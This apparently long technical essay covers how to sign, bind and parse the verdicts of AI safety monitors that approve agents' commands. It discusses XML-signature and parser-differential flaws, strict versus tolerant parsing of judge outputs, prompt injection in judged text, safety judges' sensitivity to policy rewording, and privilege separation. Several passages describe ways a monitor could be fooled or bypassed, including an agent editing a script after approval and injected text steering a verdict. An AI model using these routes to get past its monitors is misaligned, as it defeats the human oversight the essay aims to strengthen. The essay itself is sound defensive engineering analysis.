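The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) deliberately omits canonicalization because its designers regard it as one more thing to attack. Yelgundhalli (2021), in *Proposal of TAP-17 & Updates to POUF-1*, recommended the envelope to the developers of TUF, a framework that protects software updates from tampering. His first argument was that the receiver doesn't have to parse a document before verifying it. A receiver using JCS has to parse a message to canonicalize it, so its parser handles text from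 anyone who can send a message, whereas with DSSE only text from someone who holds a key reaches the parser for the verdict. The developers of in-toto, TUF's sister project, were planning the same change, and wrote in Google Summer of Code's *in-toto* that canonicalization "should be avoided for security reasons".

DSSE signs each message together with a label for its type, which prevents a signed message of one kind from passing for another. The signing function in Secure Systems Lab's *package dsse*, a Go library, takes the type as a string and the message as raw bytes. Suppose a company uses one key to sign both its monitor's live verdicts and the expected answers in its test suite. Without a signed type, someone could present an expected answer of "allow" as a live verdict.

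The security firm Latacora came to a similar conclusion in *How (not) to sign a JSON object* (2019). It describes canonicalization as just the usual way to get an exact sequence of bytes to check, and says the sender can avoid it by attaching the bytes.

An envelope is inconvenient because people usually have to decode the verdict before they can read it, and the company has to keep the original bytes for as long as anyone may want to check the signature. This seems a minor inconvenience for a verdict of a few dozen characters. A team could also store a readable copy for searching, as long as no program acts on the copy.

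### The record of XML signatures

XML signatures are a good test of the argument because engineers have long used them in a setting that resembles a monitor and its enforcer. In SAML, a standard for signing in to many applications with one account, an identity provider confirms a user's identity and sends the application a signed XML message. The application reads the username from the message and logs the user in. The message often travels through the user's browser, where the user can alter it.

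An XML signature typically sits inside the document it covers. To check the signature, the receiver has to remove it and restore the exact bytes that the sender signed. SSOReady, a vendor of sign-on software, explains that the receiver can't know which spaces and line breaks originally surrounded the content, so both sides put the XML into canonical form.

This led to the mismatch that Latacora warns about. The common method of canonicalization removes comments. If a comment split a username in two, the canonicalizer joined the halves, but many applications read only the part before the comment. Those applications accepted the signature, which was valid for the full username, and logged the user in to the account named by the first part.

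Researchers found a more serious case in ruby-saml, a widely used Ruby library. According to GitHub's *Sign in as anyone*, the library used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, in a single signature check. GitHub Security Lab noted that the two parsers can build entirely different document structures from the same input.

An XML signature covers a short element containing a hash of the user's details, which is a fingerprint computed from their bytes. Because the signature doesn't cover the details directly, the receiver has to verify the signature on that element and also check that the hash matches the details. In ruby-saml, the two checks could succeed on different parts of the document. The software could verify a genuine signature on a genuine hash while comparing invented details with an invented hash that nobody had signed. An attacker who had a single valid signature from the organisation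 could therefore log in as any of its users.

The maintainers released a fix in March 2025 that kept both parsers, since removing one would have broken existing applications. GitHub considered the broken link between the two checks the more fundamental fault. The library had already extracted the signed element, and taking the hash from there would have made it secure in this case even with two parsers. Using one parser is a simple way to ensure that a program acts on the data it has checked, but a program with two can also do this by using only data from the part it has verified.

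Two more advisories followed in December 2025, both for ruby-saml versions up to 1.12.4. NVD's *CVE-2025-66567* reported that the fix for one of the earlier flaws was incomplete in those versions, and that the two parsers still allowed an attacker to bypass the login. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025) described a flaw in the canonicalization step. When the canonicalizer received invalid XML, it could return an empty string, which ruby-saml then hashed as if canonicalization had succeeded.

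Much of this supports DSSE's designers. Canonicalization caused the mismatch over comments and the failure with the empty string. It may also explain the second parser, since GitHub's researcher believed the developers had added Nokogiri because REXML couldn't canonicalize. A receiver that verified a block of bytes and then read only that block would have avoided all these faults.

The record is weaker evidence against JCS. Rundgren and colleagues expected fewer problems than XML had, partly because JSON has no namespaces or default values, which complicate canonical XML. According to GitHub, the ruby-saml flaw also depended on XML's two-stage check, which can leave the signature and the hash disconnected. A gateway that signs a short verdict as a whole doesn't need the second stage. Still, a team that controls both ends of the connection gains little from canonicalizing on receipt, and signing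 the bytes gives it one less component to get wrong.

### What a verified parser can guarantee

In *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) show how far proof can replace trust in these components. They worked with CBOR, a binary format for the same kinds of data as JSON. CBOR normally allows several encodings of one value. For example, the number 5 can be encoded in one, two, three, five or nine bytes. A stricter version, Deterministically Encoded CBOR, requires the shortest encoding of every whole number, a fixed order for the fields and a stated length for every list.

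Ramananandro and colleagues gave the first proof that this version is *non-malleable*, meaning that each value has exactly one encoding. If p is the parser and b₁ and b₂ are two complete messages, then

p(b₁) = p(b₂) = v implies b₁ = b₂.

They also proved that parsing their software's output returns the original value, the property that Hermerschmidt and colleagues asked for. A computer checked these proofs, which cover both the format and the working C and Rust code. The code validates a whole message before reading any of it and refuses to build an object with a repeated name.

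Another of their tools checks schemas and rejects those in which a value can fit two descriptions. For example, if a field can be either a whole number or any value at all, the number 42 fits both, and two programs could classify it differently. When the team applied the tool to COSE, the standard for signing CBOR messages, they found two places where the standard's schema didn't match its text.

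Their COSE software has the link that ruby-saml lacked. Its verification function takes a public key and a message and returns either the payload or nothing, and the proof guarantees that the key's owner signed any payload the function returns. A programmer who uses only that result can't act on an unsigned part of the message by mistake. The check is also fast, taking about 58 microseconds for a message with an 896-byte payload, nearly all of it spent on the cryptography.

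The software doesn't support decimal fractions, so a monitor would have to report a risk of 0.4 as 40 out of 100. It also rejects COSE messages that don't use the deterministic encoding, even though the standard permits some of them. This strictness is an advantage for a verdict format, since the same team usually writes the sender too. A bigger limitation is that the proofs apply only to this software. If the audit tool reads the same bytes with another library, nobody has proved that it will find the same values or reject what the verified parser rejects.

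### Tying the verdict to the item

A signed "allow" that doesn't identify what it allows is valid for any command. Each verdict therefore needs to identify the item the monitor judged, and the enforcing program needs to check that the item matches before it acts.

The simplest way to connect an approval to a request is with an identifier for the request. If the program accepts each identifier only once, nobody can reuse an old approval. But the identifier stays the same if the content changes, so an agent could get approval to run a script and then edit it before it runs. A hash of the script would reveal the edit, because changing a single character changes the hash.

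A hash alone identifies the content but not the occasion. A command to empty a folder has the same hash every time, even though the folder may contain rubbish one day and someone's thesis the next. It is safer to include both the hash and an identifier for the occasion. The gateway should add them, because a language model may miscopy a long string of digits, and the text it is judging may influence what it writes.

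Several formats for signed records already use hashes. *COSE Hash Envelope* (Lasker and Birkholz, 2025) defines a way to sign the hash of content stored elsewhere, so that a receiver can check the signature without having the content. That suits an audit log, which may have to record a decision about a private document without including the document. The Canonical Payload Binding draft, hosted by the IETF, has designers declare how to canonicalize a record and which fields to leave out, so that anyone can derive the same identifier from the same content. Bernstein, a small software project, writes its audit records in canonical JSON, signs the bytes in a DSSE envelope and lists the hash of every file concerned, which lets an auditor match a record to an archive without parsing the rest of it.

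The hash protects only what went into it. If the gateway hashes the command that runs a script but not the script itself, the hash check won't detect an edit to the script. If the monitor received a shortened version of a long command, the hash of the full command ties the verdict to text that the monitor never received.

Even a hash of the complete command doesn't guarantee that the monitor and the enforcing program interpreted it the same way. Agents usually propose tool calls in JSON, and two parsers may read the same bytes as different commands. The hash would match, but the program would run a command that the monitor had not judged. To prevent this, the gateway can parse the tool call once, show the monitor the result, and pass that same result to the code that runs it.

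## The case for tolerant parsing

A strict format helps only if the monitor follows it. Language models often reach a sound verdict but get the format slightly wrong, such as by adding a sentence before the JSON or leaving out the closing bracket. A strict parser rejects such a reply, and the system has to act as if the monitor had written nothing. A tolerant parser extracts the verdict from the surrounding text or repairs the format.

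### What strict parsers discard

Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, measured how many usable replies a strict parser can reject. They gave models a numerical claim and some evidence, and asked for `{"label": true}` or `{"label": false}`. With one prompt, the strict parser rejected 3,599 of a small model's 6,175 replies (58.3%). Nearly all the rejected replies contained a valid label, typically followed by a paragraph of reasoning. A relaxed parser that took the first label anywhere in the reply failed on only 115 of the 6,175 (1.9%).

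Most of the recovered verdicts were correct, and accuracy among the replies the parser could read rose from 85.7% to 90.2%. However, on claims that Aarnes and Setty had reworded but kept true, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.5%. They concluded that the strict parser had been accidentally filtering out wrong answers. The relaxed parser would also have missed any change of verdict in the reasoning after the first label.

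Larger models did better, but with a plain prompt the strict parser still rejected 2.5% to 4% of replies from GPT-5.4 Pro and 6.6% to 16.2% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the type of claim. At those rates, a monitor reviewing 1,000 commands a day would leave between 25 and 162 of them without a usable verdict. Letting those commands through would leave them unreviewed, but blocking them would make users lose work for no good reason, and those users might then switch the monitor off.

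How often a model follows a format depends partly on the format. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general-purpose models as judges, first checking whether they could follow four formats. This check used 15 inoffensive items, so that no model would have a reason to refuse. It did not measure whether the verdicts were right.

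| Format | What the reply had to contain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict at the end | An explanation, then one of two labels | Inconsistent |
| Verdict in brackets | A label in double square brackets, anywhere | Reliable from about 1.5 billion parameters up |
| JSON with other text | A valid JSON object, anywhere | Reliable from about 1.5 billion parameters up |
| Pure JSON | A JSON object and nothing else | Only a few models complied consistently |

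Biskupski and Kleber chose the third format and kept the models that followed it in at least 90% of replies. This removed seven models, six with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer and one with 3 billion. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

They then made an exception for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading commercial model at the time, which sometimes omitted closing brackets or put stray spaces inside field names and verdicts. They did not want to exclude it so early, so they loosened their parser to handle these errors. They later selected it as one of 12 models for accuracy and speed, which suggests that strict parsing would have excluded a capable judge. But the exception also meant that the seven small models had to pass a stricter test than Gemini did.

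Correct formatting was easier on inoffensive items than on the material monitors are meant to catch. Most of the 12 selected models later formatted about 99% of their replies correctly. But the rate commonly fell to between 74% and 85% when models with up to 32 billion parameters used the longest prompt to judge attempts to break another model's safety rules. A team that tests its format only on harmless text may therefore underestimate how many verdicts it will lose.

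Some of these failures contained no verdict to recover. A few models refused to judge harmful text, and others answered `somewhat_similar` when the prompt allowed only `similar` and `not_similar`. A parser that rounded this to `similar` would record a verdict the model never gave. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for judges, counts refusals separately from malformed replies, and its parser has to recognize how each family of models words a refusal.

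Many of Biskupski and Kleber's models are now old, but newer ones still make format errors. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics puzzles, light clean-up of the answers raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 points and never lowered any model's score. Those answers had several parts, so they could go wrong in more places than a verdict can. Larger models don't always follow formats better. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, on a hard science test, a parser failed on 21.2% of answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus but only 4.9% from the 8-billion-parameter version.

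### Postel's principle and its critics

The idea of tolerating other people's errors appears in an early specification of TCP, the protocol programs use to exchange data reliably. In that specification, RFC Editor's *DoD standard Transmission Control Protocol* (1980), Jon Postel wrote, "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others." Engineers call this the robustness principle, or Postel's law. Programmers may read an unclear specification differently, but more of their programs can work together if each one sends only the plainest form and accepts any reasonable one.

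Programmers can follow Postel's principle without trusting senders. A later internet standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Robustness Principle*, repeats the advice and then tells programmers to assume that the network is full of malicious senders.

BoundaryML, the company behind a programming tool called BAML, applies the principle to language models. Its *Schema-Aligned Parsing* argues that strict formats may suit these models badly because one error can invalidate a whole reply. The company's parser changes an imperfect reply until it fits the schema. BoundaryML's *Why BAML* reports that, on a test of tool calls, Claude 3 Haiku scored 91.7% with this method and 57.3% with its built-in function calling, while GPT-4o scored 93% and 87.4%, respectively. These are a vendor's figures for old models, and the test did not involve verdicts.

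The main criticism of tolerant parsing comes from Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, which the Internet Architecture Board published as RFC 9413. They agree that programs should survive faulty and hostile input. They object to programs that silently accept it, because the developers of a faulty program then never learn of its mistake. Eventually every new program has to tolerate the same mistake, although no specification mentions it.

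Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable outcomes. If most programs are strict, a new program that breaks the rules fails at once and its developers fix it. If most are tolerant, the faulty program works, and later programs have to accept its errors too.

A company's verdict parsers could come to disagree in the same way if the developers of the enforcing program added an exception whenever a reply failed to parse. The developers of the audit tool could discover those exceptions only by reading the code or by trial and error. If they added different exceptions, the two programs might extract opposite decisions from a reply that a strict parser would have rejected.

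The Board's support for Thomson and Schinazi's document was broad but not unanimous, and their advice applies only to software that people can update. A team that runs a monitor is usually in a good position to follow this advice, because it can change the prompt even if it can't change the model. In one of Aarnes and Setty's tests, adding two worked examples to the prompt cut rejected replies from 17.9% to 2.4%. The prompt that led to 58.3% of replies being rejected also had examples, but those included written reasoning, which the model may have imitated.

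*Postel's Law again* (2017), a blog post on digital preservation, argues that most objections to tolerant parsing don't apply to an archive, which has to read whatever other people wrote. An auditor examining last year's verdicts is in much the same position, because nobody can update an old log.

A team can also write its tolerance into the specification, as network engineers did with BGP, the protocol internet providers use to tell each other which routes are available. Thomson and Schinazi recount that the original standard required a router to reset the connection when it received a malformed update, but many operators did something milder, such as treating the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard adopted this practice and gave precise rules for each kind of error, so that every router could handle errors the same way. Momot and colleagues' advice to add common variants to the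 grammar has the same purpose.

The extra rules should cover only variants with one possible meaning. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) tests an alternative parser that accepts such variants without consulting the correct answers. Accepting a variant is safer than filling in missing information. In *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, published in Communications of the ACM, Eric Allman describes how Sendmail, the mail program he wrote, added the local domain to email addresses that lacked one. This worked within most companies but not on servers that hosted mail for many organisations, where the local domain could be the wrong one.

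### Searching for keywords

A keyword search is one of the loosest ways to read a verdict. According to *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, the documentation for NVIDIA's keyword parser, "yes" means by default that the content is unsafe, but in a fact-checking task it means that the content is safe. The library uses the same parser for both and inverts the result for fact-checking, so a developer who reused the fact-checking code would have to remember the inversion.

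The developer of such a parser probably has a few replies in mind, such as "Yes" or "No" followed by an explanation. The parser accepts many more. If Σ* stands for all possible strings, a search for the word *w* accepts the language

Σ* *w* Σ*,

which is any text with *w* somewhere in it. This is a regular language, so it is easy to check whether two such parsers accept the same strings. The trouble is that the monitor writes in English, where a word can appear in a denial, a quotation or a hypothetical. The search gives the same result each time.

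Asking a monitor to explain its decision may improve its judgement but make its verdict harder to parse, because longer replies are more likely to contain keywords for both decisions. If a reply contains no keyword, the result depends on the parser's default.

The search is even less reliable if it also matches parts of words. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes this mistake in a study of whether small models give in when a user disagrees. A judge labelled each answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR, and the parser looked for CORRECT first. Since "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the parser recorded every wrong answer as right. The first run recorded 190 of 200 answers as correct and none as incorrect. The researchers had already read transcripts with wrong answers, so they knew this was impossible. They changed the parser to match whole words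 and to check for INCORRECT first.

A company might not notice the same mistake in a live monitor, because a log with no "block" verdicts could also mean that nothing dangerous happened that week.

Automatic repair is also risky when opposite labels look alike. BoundaryML's parser uses a form of edit distance, which in its simplest version counts the characters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one string into another. By that count, "unsafe" and "Safe." (with a capital and a full stop) are both two edits from "safe". BoundaryML's version may weigh these changes differently. A team can reduce the risk by choosing labels that look different, such as "allow" and "block".

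### MedVision's two scores

*MedVision* (Yao, Zong and colleagues, 2025) asks models to locate organs and tumours in medical scans and measure sizes, angles and distances. The models must put their final numbers between answer tags. Some write correct measurements elsewhere in the reply, and a strict parser counts these replies as failures.

To separate the two problems, the project produces two sets of scores, which MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* explains. A strict parser reads only what is between the tags. Then a second language model rereads every reply and looks for the answer wherever it appears. For 18 models, the two methods found an answer in these shares of replies:

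| Task | Replies | Strict parser | With the second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tumour size | 43,938 | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angle or distance | 37,080 | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4% | 98.4% |

The gap measures how often a model gave an answer in the wrong format. It does not measure accuracy, since "success" here means only that the parser found the required numbers. The gap varies greatly between models. For Llama-3.2-11B, the success rate on tumour size rose from 14.5% with strict parsing to 97.9% with tolerant parsing, so almost all its apparent failures were formatting errors. Someone who saw only the strict score could easily conclude that the model could not do the task.

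MedVision restricts the second model. It isn't given the scan or the correct answer, and it can't overrule an answer that the strict parser found. It has to quote the sentence containing the answer, and ordinary code then checks that the sentence occurs in the tested model's reply and reads the numbers from it. This prevents the second model from adding an invented number to the results. It could still choose an intermediate result by mistake, because the check shows only that the tested model wrote the number.

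The second model's output also varies between runs, even on identical hardware, so the project advises researchers to publish the saved output. The documentation describes the strict parser's scores as the published ones, but the current version of the paper reports the tolerant parser's scores, so anyone comparing MedVision figures needs to know which parser produced them.

A language model used as a parser may also report a verdict that the text doesn't contain. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), three models read other models' analyses of whether code had a security flaw. About 5,200 analyses had no verdict line. The three readers found a verdict in at least 99.7% of these, but the share they read as "vulnerable" ranged from 44% to 57%. Many of these analyses may have stated a conclusion in prose. Still, a system that used such a reader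 would almost never register a verdict as unreadable, so its default for unreadable verdicts would hardly ever apply.

### Scoring a model and stopping a command

In an evaluation, a misread verdict makes a score less accurate, and researchers can often estimate by how much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) covers 52,500 judgements, of which 5.8% had no readable verdict. Its analysis counted these as positive, then as negative, then excluded them. The choice changed error rates by at most 6.1 percentage points, and by less than two points for five of the seven judges.

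The effect can be far larger. On one of Aarnes and Setty's datasets, a model's accuracy was 95.3% when they ignored its unreadable replies and 59.6% when they counted them as errors. Readers can interpret such a result if the researchers publish both figures.

Researchers can also correct a parser and run it again. The team whose parser confused CORRECT with INCORRECT had saved its transcripts, so regrading them took only minutes. But if an enforcing program misreads "block" as "allow", the agent may delete a folder before anyone finds the mistake. A low average error rate is also less reassuring in enforcement, because an attacker can concentrate on the cases that the parser misreads.

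A parser that misreads "allow" as "block" usually causes a delay, but one that misreads "block" as "allow" can cause lasting harm. A team could therefore accept a few irregular spellings of "block" but require "allow" to match the format exactly. This would preserve many of the warnings that a strict parser discards, without making approvals any easier to get. It would also produce some needless blocks, which an attacker might provoke to disrupt the service.

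A tolerant parser can help even if the company never acts on the verdicts it recovers. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) scores answers strictly and uses lenient parsing only to find out whether a failure was a wrong answer or a formatting error. A company could do the same with its monitor's rejected replies. If most of them contain a clear verdict, the company should change the prompt or have the software [enforce the format](#) while the model writes.

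## The case that the format is not the main weakness

A monitor can write a correctly formatted "allow" for a command it should have blocked. So even someone who fully accepts the case for strict formats could think a team should spend most of its effort on improving the monitor's judgement.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests that a strict format does little for correctness. It tested models that handle customers' requests and output orders, comparing JSON requested in the prompt with an enforced JSON schema. The largest of four models got 83.0% of orders right with the prompt and 81.3% with the schema, a difference well within chance. The schema helped some smaller models a little. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of accepting unsafe orders fell from 13.3% to 8.3%.

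The paper recommends using separate code to check each order against the shop's catalogue and safety rules before carrying it out. A monitor's verdict is harder to check because no catalogue lists every harmful command, and if one existed, the team could use it instead of the monitor.

### Processing flaws and forwarding flaws

Erik Poll, a supporter of LangSec, raised a version of this objection in *LangSec revisited* (2018). He argued that LangSec had concentrated on one kind of input flaw and neglected another.

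A *processing flaw* is a bug in the code that handles an input, such as a parser that writes past the end of its memory. An attacker who exploits it uses behaviour that the programmers added by accident. A *forwarding flaw* arises when a program passes input to a second system, which then does what its designers intended. The programmers' mistake was to let an outsider trigger that behaviour.

The standard example involves SQL, the language programs usually use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up a restaurant by pasting its name into a query between single quotation marks. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), a post from Austria's computer emergency team, gives the example of a restaurant called Fred's Pizza. The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and the text after it as part of the command. This name only causes an error, but a hostile user could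 choose one that ends in a working command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the name separately, so the database never treats the name as part of the command.

LangSec's usual remedies would not have helped, because the database's parser has no bug. Poll wrote that forwarding flaws may remain "even if we can get rid of all parser bugs". Attackers may even prefer forwarding flaws. He observed that people who send malicious documents often choose a Word macro, an intended feature, over a bug found only in a particular PDF viewer.

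A monitor that reads untrusted text has a forwarding flaw. Software pastes the text into a prompt for a model built to respond to language, so the text can influence the monitor's decision in ways its developers did not intend. A stricter grammar for the verdict can't prevent this, because it can happen even when every parser works correctly.

A monitor is harder to defend against injection than a database in one respect. Poll describes an early defence against SQL injection that checks whether user input changes the shape of a query's parse tree and, if it does, treats the query as corrupted. Nobody can run that test on a prompt, because English has no agreed grammar that gives each prompt a single tree.

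### One channel for data and instructions

In the 1960s, American telephone exchanges received control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls. Bruce Schneier recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) that AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not fix the general problem until a new system moved the control signals to a separate channel.

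Schneier argues that language models have the same weakness, because the developer's instructions and the material to be processed reach the model together. He thinks separating the two is harder than it was for the telephone network, since people want a model's behaviour to depend on what it reads. A monitor especially needs this dependence, because it would be useless if the text it judged had no effect on its verdict. Its developers want the text to count as evidence and never as an instruction, but both kinds of influence pass through the same model.

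In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He warns that many security specialists expect prompt injection to have a cure like the parameterised query. A database has separate operations for storing a value and carrying out a command, so engineers can enforce the boundary between them, but a language model has only one operation, predicting the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to favour its instructions, or marking which part of the prompt is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

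David C notes that even putting outside content in XML tags can make an attack harder. But such labels "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Some researchers are trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and a word ordinarily gets the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or in data. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates the embeddings of data, so that the model receives data and instructions differently. Models with this change separated the two better, even without special safety training. David C's account is therefore true of ordinary models but need not be true of every future one. However, a better score on a separation test gives much weaker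 assurance than a parameterised query does.

Schneier on Security's essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" but later admits that nobody knows whether a model with a single channel could be immune. The later statement seems closer to the evidence.

### Rewording the policy

Monitors can also give unreliable verdicts when nobody is attacking them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) kept the judged material the same and changed only the wording of the policy the judge applied.

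The study used 500 records of agents' behaviour from two public benchmarks. A judge received a record and a policy with six rules, and had to answer SAFE or UNSAFE. Another model reworded the policy in three ways that should not change its meaning: changing the sentence structure (from active to passive, for example), replacing words with synonyms, or moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each new version kept the policy's force, scope, exceptions and three other features.

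One sample rule reads, "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The synonym version prohibits "disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent". Few people would expect the new wording to change the outcome of a case, though a lawyer might dispute that consent and authorization are the same thing.

Because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, Weng and colleagues subtracted that variation:

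excess changes = P(verdict changes after rewording) − P(verdict changes on an identical rerun)

As a control, they also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. A good judge should change many verdicts in response, nearly all from UNSAFE to SAFE. They tested four small, cheap models of the kind companies often use as judges and one larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Judge | Excess changes, all three rewordings | Excess changes, exceptions moved | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient policy |
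| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Rewording the policy had a statistically significant overall effect for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. The effect also appeared in clear cases, where the benchmark's strict and lenient human labels agreed. In one of these, an agent had republished public-health material, and both labels were "safe". DeepSeek answered SAFE three times under the original policy and again under the version in the passive voice. With synonyms, or with the exceptions moved, it answered UNSAFE and cited the agent's use of copyrighted content.

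The judges tested by Weng and colleagues were clearly applying the policy's content, though they were also somewhat sensitive to its wording. Every judge changed far more verdicts when the policy became lenient than when only its wording changed, by a factor of more than four even for Gemini. Of the 516 verdicts that changed with the lenient policy, all but one changed in the expected direction. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

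That sensitivity is still large enough to matter. If a company's commands resembled the test records, an excess of 3.5% would mean about 35 additional changed verdicts per 1,000 commands after an editor tidied up the policy. Irrelevant details such as a version number and a review date may also have an effect. When the researchers added them, the four smaller judges changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of their verdicts, mostly towards UNSAFE, although these figures include the ordinary variation between runs.

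The larger model did better, with no excess changes. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts came from clear cases under equivalent policies. But it changed its verdicts about as often when the policy stayed the same, so the 31% may have little to do with wording.

The results may not carry over to other policies. With a second policy, the smaller judges' excess changes ranged from 0.5% to 6.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of them to the most. A team would need to repeat the test with its own policy, which may have hundreds of clauses. The test also measures consistency rather than accuracy. When a verdict changes, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

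Most of this supports the sceptics. Three of the four smaller judges returned a readable verdict every time, so a stricter format would not have prevented their changes. The fourth, Gemini, answered the reworded policy with malformed JSON in 153 of 735 comparisons. The 7.6% in the table excludes those comparisons, and counting each as a changed verdict would raise the figure to 26.6%. For Gemini, the format may have been a bigger problem than the wording.

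### Measuring what remains

LangSec's supporters can concede that a grammar doesn't make a verdict correct. In an abstract for LangSec's 2026 workshop, O'Connor calls formal limits on what agents can express "a necessary condition for enforcing human intent", so other conditions may also be needed. One reason to fix the format first is that a team can then measure the monitor's judgement.

Suppose a monitor gives the wrong verdict in a fraction *e* of cases, and the parser reverses a fraction *m* of verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. The system then takes the wrong decision in this fraction of cases:

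e(1 − m) + (1 − e)m

If the monitor gets 5% of verdicts wrong and the parser independently reverses 3%, the total error rate is 7.7%. A team that sees only the total can't tell whether to work on the monitor or the parser. Some errors also cancel out, because reversing a wrong verdict makes it right, so fixing the monitor can expose parser errors that used to be harmless. When the parser makes no errors, the observed error rate is the monitor's own.

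In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), small models that were asked for a format only in the prompt answered correctly 31.5% of the time, but only 24.5% of their replies were both correct and usable. With an enforced schema, both figures were 26.8%, so nearly every remaining failure was a wrong answer in a valid format.

Those failures can be harder to notice. Valid but wrong replies, calculated by subtracting the correct, usable replies from all the valid ones, rose from 45.5% to 72.2%. *The Constraint Tax* recommends that teams track this number separately, because such replies pass every parser and validator. Software can block an action when the monitor's verdict is malformed, but a wrong "allow" in the correct format would let the action through. Forcing the model to write a valid verdict may therefore remove a warning that rejecting malformed verdicts would preserve.

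A team also has to count the verdicts it rejects, since leaving them out can make a model look far more accurate, as it did in Aarnes and Setty's tests.

Even a carefully measured error rate describes only the material in the test. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, point out that prompt injection detectors often do well on fixed benchmarks but fail against attackers who adapt to them. A monitor that errs on 1% of a test set may err much more often on commands from someone looking for its mistakes.

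### What a misled monitor can pass on

LangSec's other reply is that a narrow format limits the damage when a monitor is misled. Jacob and colleagues tested this idea on agents that have to use untrusted text. In their design, the model that takes actions never sees the text. A separate model reads it, can't take any action, and passes on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can carry an instruction. The design also limits the length of any list of values, so that nobody can spell out a message in it.

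In their tests, this defence stopped every attack. Without it, attacks on an agent that arranged meetings had succeeded 63% of the time. The agent's success rate at ordinary tasks hardly changed (90% before, 91% after). For an agent that repaired software, the success rate of attacks fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs it fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%, because the model making the repairs could no longer read the bug reports.

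The same method can protect an agent from its monitor's explanations. If the monitor quotes the judged text when it explains a correct "block", an instruction in that text could reach the agent. Requiring the monitor to choose its reason from a fixed list would prevent this, but the agent would learn less about how to proceed safely. For forwarding flaws, Poll similarly recommends replacing free strings with more restricted types of data.

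However, Jacob and colleagues exclude deception from their guarantee. An attacker can't send the second model an instruction, but might still lead the first to report something false. In their shopping agent, the first model scores how strongly each review supports the product, and the software takes the median, so one dishonest review usually has little effect. A single monitor gives only one verdict, so there are no others to offset a false one. Reducing the verdict to one true-or-false value stops the monitor from passing on instructions, but that value still decides whether the command runs.

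To limit the harm from a false "allow", a team has to restrict the action as well as the verdict. David C recommends ordinary software safeguards that limit what a system can do, whatever the model outputs. Von Hippel and Miyazono suggest enforcing rules on the tools themselves, such as never allowing a database tool to delete data, or letting the tool work only on a temporary copy. The monitor could then refuse actions that the rules permit, but it could not approve actions that the rules forbid. It would still have to judge the permitted actions, some of which may be harmful in ways that no simple rule describes. Software that enforces a rule by inspecting commands also has to interpret each command the same way the database will.

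## Whether programs that share a format read it alike

The arguments for a strict grammar and for a canonical form both depend on programs being able to agree on how to read a format. Supporters think a good specification and careful parsers will achieve this. Sceptics can point out that web servers, browsers and databases disagreed despite having published specifications. Engineers have tried several kinds of fix over more than twenty years, but some only moved the disagreement to another pair of programs.

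### Eighteen disagreements and their causes

Ali and Smith looked for the root causes of 18 known parser differentials and found eight recurring patterns.

| Pattern | Example | What the readers disagreed on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming bug | App permissions in Apple's iOS | Where a malformed comment ended |
| Ambiguous end marker | Internet Explorer's address bar | Where a web address ended |
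| One format inside another | Zoom's chat messages | How many characters some bytes stood for |
| Different canonical forms | A proxy from F5 Networks | Which parts of a web address to drop |
| Ignored meaning | GitLab's proxy | Whether a header changed the type of request |
| Repeated names | Android app packages | Which of two files with the same name counted |
| Human reader | A PDF viewer's warning | Whether a file's name was part of the warning |
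| Ambiguous specification | Email addresses | Whether a host name may contain an underscore |

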